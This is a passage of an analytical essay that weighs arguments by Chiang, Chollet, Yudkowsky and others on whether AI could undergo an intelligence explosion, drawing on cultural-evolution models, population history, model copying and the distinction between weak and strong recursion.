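Henrich used the model to explain why Tasmanians seemed to have lost complex tools after rising seas cut them off from mainland Australia. Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd found a similar pattern in 2010 when they compared traditional fishing tools on ten Pacific islands or island groups. Malekula, with about 1,100 people, had 13 kinds of tool, while Hawaii, with about 275,000, had 71. Collard, Ruttle and colleagues (2013), in *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies*, studied 40 groups of farmers and herders and found richer and more complex toolkits in larger populations. *Modelling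 effects of inter-group contact* explains that contact between groups can have a similar effect because it lets people combine tools and ideas from both groups.

Other evidence conflicts with this. *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* cites a review which found that Tasmanians lost simple bone tools but still made stone tools, clothes and canoes. It also reports an experiment in which people made paper planes after seeing the work of one, two or four earlier participants. The planes flew further over successive generations only when people had seen one participant's work, perhaps because those who saw more had too much to keep in mind. *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture* (Querbes, Vaesen and Houkes, 2014) found that population size matters much less in such models when complexity is defined differently.

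So having more people to learn from sometimes helps. Even Henrich's model gives little support to Chiang's figure of eight billion, because each doubling of the group adds only 0.69β to the change per generation. The eight-billionth learner therefore adds far less than the eight-thousandth.

### Chimpanzees and chess players

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), answered Chollet almost line by line in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). His main objection is that Chollet's reasoning would also rule out the gap between chimpanzees and people. Chimpanzees too depend on their bodies, their environment and one another, and even the cleverest has never built a rocket, yet people have reached the Moon.

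Yudkowsky argues that we can learn little about other kinds of mind from the limits of the cleverest people, because all human brains share nearly the same design. If a new mental ability needed ten genes, each carried by half the population, only about one person in a thousand (0.5^10) would have all ten. That is too few for natural selection to favour the combination strongly. So nobody is born with a complex ability that other people completely lack, but a machine with a different design could have one.

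Defenders of the collective view can reply that much of the gap between chimpanzees and people is cultural. Chollet says that a clever person raised in the jungle would be only "a hairless ape". But chimpanzees have some culture too. *Collective knowledge and the dynamics of culture in chimpanzees* describes a group that combined several members' discoveries into a new way of using a tool, which others then learned by watching. Chimpanzee groups have still not accumulated anything like human technology, so something about human brains must make that accumulation possible.

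*The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* describes a simulation in which this difference could begin with how accurately animals copy one another. Where social learning was already common, it evolved together with large brains under a wide range of conditions, but only if copying was more than about 85% accurate. If that is right, a modest improvement in individuals can greatly increase how much knowledge a group accumulates. Chollet would then be right that human ability depends on culture, and Yudkowsky would be right that a better brain can still make an enormous difference.

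Yudkowsky's other main example is AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself. In three days it surpassed everything people had learned about the game over centuries, which no person could do alone. This refutes any general rule that a single system can't outdo a civilisation's accumulated knowledge. But unlike most research, Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, and a program can play it millions of times without waiting for anything outside the computer.

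Yudkowsky also mentions a chess game that Garry Kasparov played in 1999 against thousands of people, who voted on their moves over the internet with advice from four strong players. Kasparov won, and Yudkowsky infers that people combine their abilities poorly because speech is slow. However, Kasparov said he had never put so much effort into a game, so the crowd must have played far better than its average member. The result fits Yudkowsky's view that adding people is inefficient, but it also fits Chollet's view that people achieve more together.

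### Whether civilisation improved at a steady pace

If machines followed the path of civilisation, their progress might not be linear. Yudkowsky points out that the world economy has grown exponentially, and Crivello adds that output per person has too. Neither fact directly contradicts Chollet's example of steady progress in physics, since economic output and scientific discovery are different things. The number of scientists has also grown enormously, so that steady progress may have required ever more work.

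The history of population is harder for Chollet to explain. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer showed that for most of history, the world's population grew faster the larger it was. We'd expect this if more people have more ideas, and those ideas lead to technology that feeds more people. The acceleration stopped in the twentieth century, as families in richer countries had fewer children. An AI company that earns more money has no similar reason to run fewer copies of its programs, though it may run out of chips or electricity.

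In *When Machines Improve Machines*, Vinding accepts that economic growth has sped up sharply in the past. He thinks that asking whether intelligence can explode amounts to asking whether the whole economy can, because nearly every person and machine contributes to progress. Recent trends in economic growth and computer hardware make him doubt that it will. His doubt is reasonable for the near future, but the human record includes both a long acceleration and its end, so we can't tell from it which one machines will repeat.

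### Changing the design of the researcher

Arabic numerals changed what people could calculate but not the basic design of their brains, whereas AI research can change the design of the system that does the research. Genewein and colleagues compare three kinds of machine improvement with the ways human abilities have grown.

| Kind of improvement | In people | In machines |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Genetic: a change in the basic design | Natural selection, usually over many generations | New code, network designs and chips |
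| Cultural: work that others can reuse | Books, proofs, tools and teaching | Software, papers, notes and training data made by earlier models |
| Cooperative: dividing up the work | Trades and professions | Groups of AI agents, so far mostly copies of a general model working in parallel |

Nearly all of Chiang's examples belong in the second row. Human genes have changed too slowly to explain much of the progress since writing began, though culture may have favoured larger brains over much longer periods, as the simulation of copying suggests. Developers can try a new network design in days or weeks, so Genewein and colleagues think that design changes could matter much more for machines than they have for people.

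Machines can also improve a great deal without a new design. AlphaZero's basic design stayed fixed while it learned from its own games, which Genewein and colleagues count as cultural improvement. Another difference weakens the comparison with people. A child spends years learning what its parents know, but a new model can start with everything its predecessor stored.

Copying also undermines Chiang's argument about doctorates. A country needs a large population to produce enough gifted physicists because nobody can duplicate the ones it has. The Manhattan Project needed a large population to recruit from, although most of those people never worked on it. If developers train one program that is good at physics, they can run thousands of copies of it without going through several thousand failed attempts for each copy.

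Developers can also change one feature of a program and compare many copies with and without the change, which nobody can do with a child to find the best teaching method. A faster computer can also shorten the thinking part of research. Yudkowsky guesses that if AI researchers' brains worked a thousand times faster, progress might be only 50 times faster, since they'd still have to wait for experiments. He didn't base that figure on measurements, but even a much smaller speed-up would be outside human experience.

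De Vries objects to Chiang's locked room example that AI systems don't work in isolation. Search engines, for example, constantly receive information from their users. Today's AI agents can also read papers, run code and consult other agents. Chiang's example is a fair warning about a program cut off from everyone else's work, but developers have no reason except safety to cut one off.

### What copying does not solve

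In Henrich's model, α is zero for programs that copy perfectly, so they don't need a large group just to preserve what they know. But a thousand copies of one physicist might all have the same idea. If the copies all make the same attempt, β is also zero, and average skill never changes, however many copies there are.

Developers can introduce variety by giving copies different instructions or by combining models from several companies. *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain* names diversity as one of three influences on innovation, along with how connected people are and how accurately they pass on what they know. Programs have clear advantages in the other two. Genewein and colleagues say it is an open question whether a group of nearly identical models can gain from working together as specialised people do.

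A program also depends on hardware and experiments outside itself. AI research can run short of chips for its experiments, and in chemistry or biology even a very fast AI has to wait for a reaction to finish.

Genewein and colleagues discuss another possible limit, the "abstraction barrier". They think a modern AI model whose training text contained only the science known before Newton would be very unlikely to reason its way to general relativity, because it would lack concepts such as universal gravitation and electromagnetism. Today's models learn such concepts from people, who worked them out through centuries of observation and experiment. No one has shown that AI can't form new concepts, and a model that could run experiments might do better than one that only reads, though it would have to wait for the results.

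The word "self" in "self-improvement" is also ambiguous. *What do people mean by “recursive self-improvement”?* distinguishes an "easy" version, in which AI researchers build a different and better AI, from a "hard" version, in which a system redesigns itself while keeping exactly the same memories and goals. The easy version is more like a teacher whose pupil becomes the better teacher than a person raising their own IQ.

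Genewein and colleagues use "self" to mean only that the process feeds back into itself. Whether a successor counts as the same individual does not affect how capable it is, though it may greatly affect whether the successor keeps its predecessor's goals. It also affects which part of the human record is relevant. If machine successors are new individuals, they resemble the generations of a civilisation more than a single mind, and even Chiang accepts that civilisation has improved recursively.

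### Weak and strong recursion

Dean Ball makes a related distinction between weak and strong recursion in his November 2026 essay *Iron Makes Iron*, published on Hyperdimensional. In weak recursion, a technology helps people produce more and better versions of it. For example, smiths used iron tools to make iron, and railways carried the materials for new railways. In strong recursion, a technology plans and builds its own successor without human direction. Ball says that as far as we know this has never happened. People pass on knowledge to their children, but they don't design their children's brains.

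Ball sees plenty of evidence of weak recursion at AI companies and almost none of strong recursion. METR had found faster progress at Anthropic on well-specified tasks, but Ball suspects that human researchers often specified those tasks, working towards goals that managers had set. His employer, OpenAI, has an interest in avoiding a ban on using AI to improve AI, but METR's finding that AI was mostly assisting people supports him on this point.

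However, Ball's distinction between weak and strong recursion is about who controls the process, and weak recursion can still be fast. Ball expects that it might raise AI capabilities more rapidly over the coming year than ever before. In the growth models, the feedback gain can be above one even if people choose every goal. We therefore can't infer an upper limit on the speed of weak recursion from the lack of strong recursion in human history.

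There may also be no sharp boundary between the two. At one company, people might choose the research questions while AI designs and runs every experiment. At another, AI might also propose the questions, and people might approve nearly all of them. Ball would want people to have real control in both cases, but we couldn't tell whether they had it by measuring how fast the models improve.

### Where the comparison holds

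The human record is a good guide to what machines can do where a limit comes from the problem itself. Researchers of any kind need information they don't already have, and some experiments can't be rushed. The record is a poor guide where the limit comes from human biology. People can't copy an expert or redesign their own brains, but that tells us little about whether programs could. It's less clear whether diversity would matter as much for machines, since its importance may depend on how groups solve problems or on how little one person can know.

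Chiang's inference from people to machines is therefore too weak to support a general conclusion about intelligence explosions. But rejecting it doesn't show that an explosion will happen. A machine could have none of the human brain's limits and still stop improving because it lacked new ideas, chips or a reliable way to judge its own work.

Researchers could test Chiang's locked room and his billions of programs directly. They could give the same open research problem, and the same total computing budget, to one AI agent, to a thousand copies of it and to a thousand agents from different models. Some groups would have access to other people's papers and new experiments, while others would have neither. If the thousand copies did hardly better than the single agent, but the mixed group did much better, Chiang and Chollet would be right that numbers alone are not enough. Researchers could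 repeat the test with each new generation of models to learn whether better individual agents make up for a smaller or less varied group, which they can't learn from human history.
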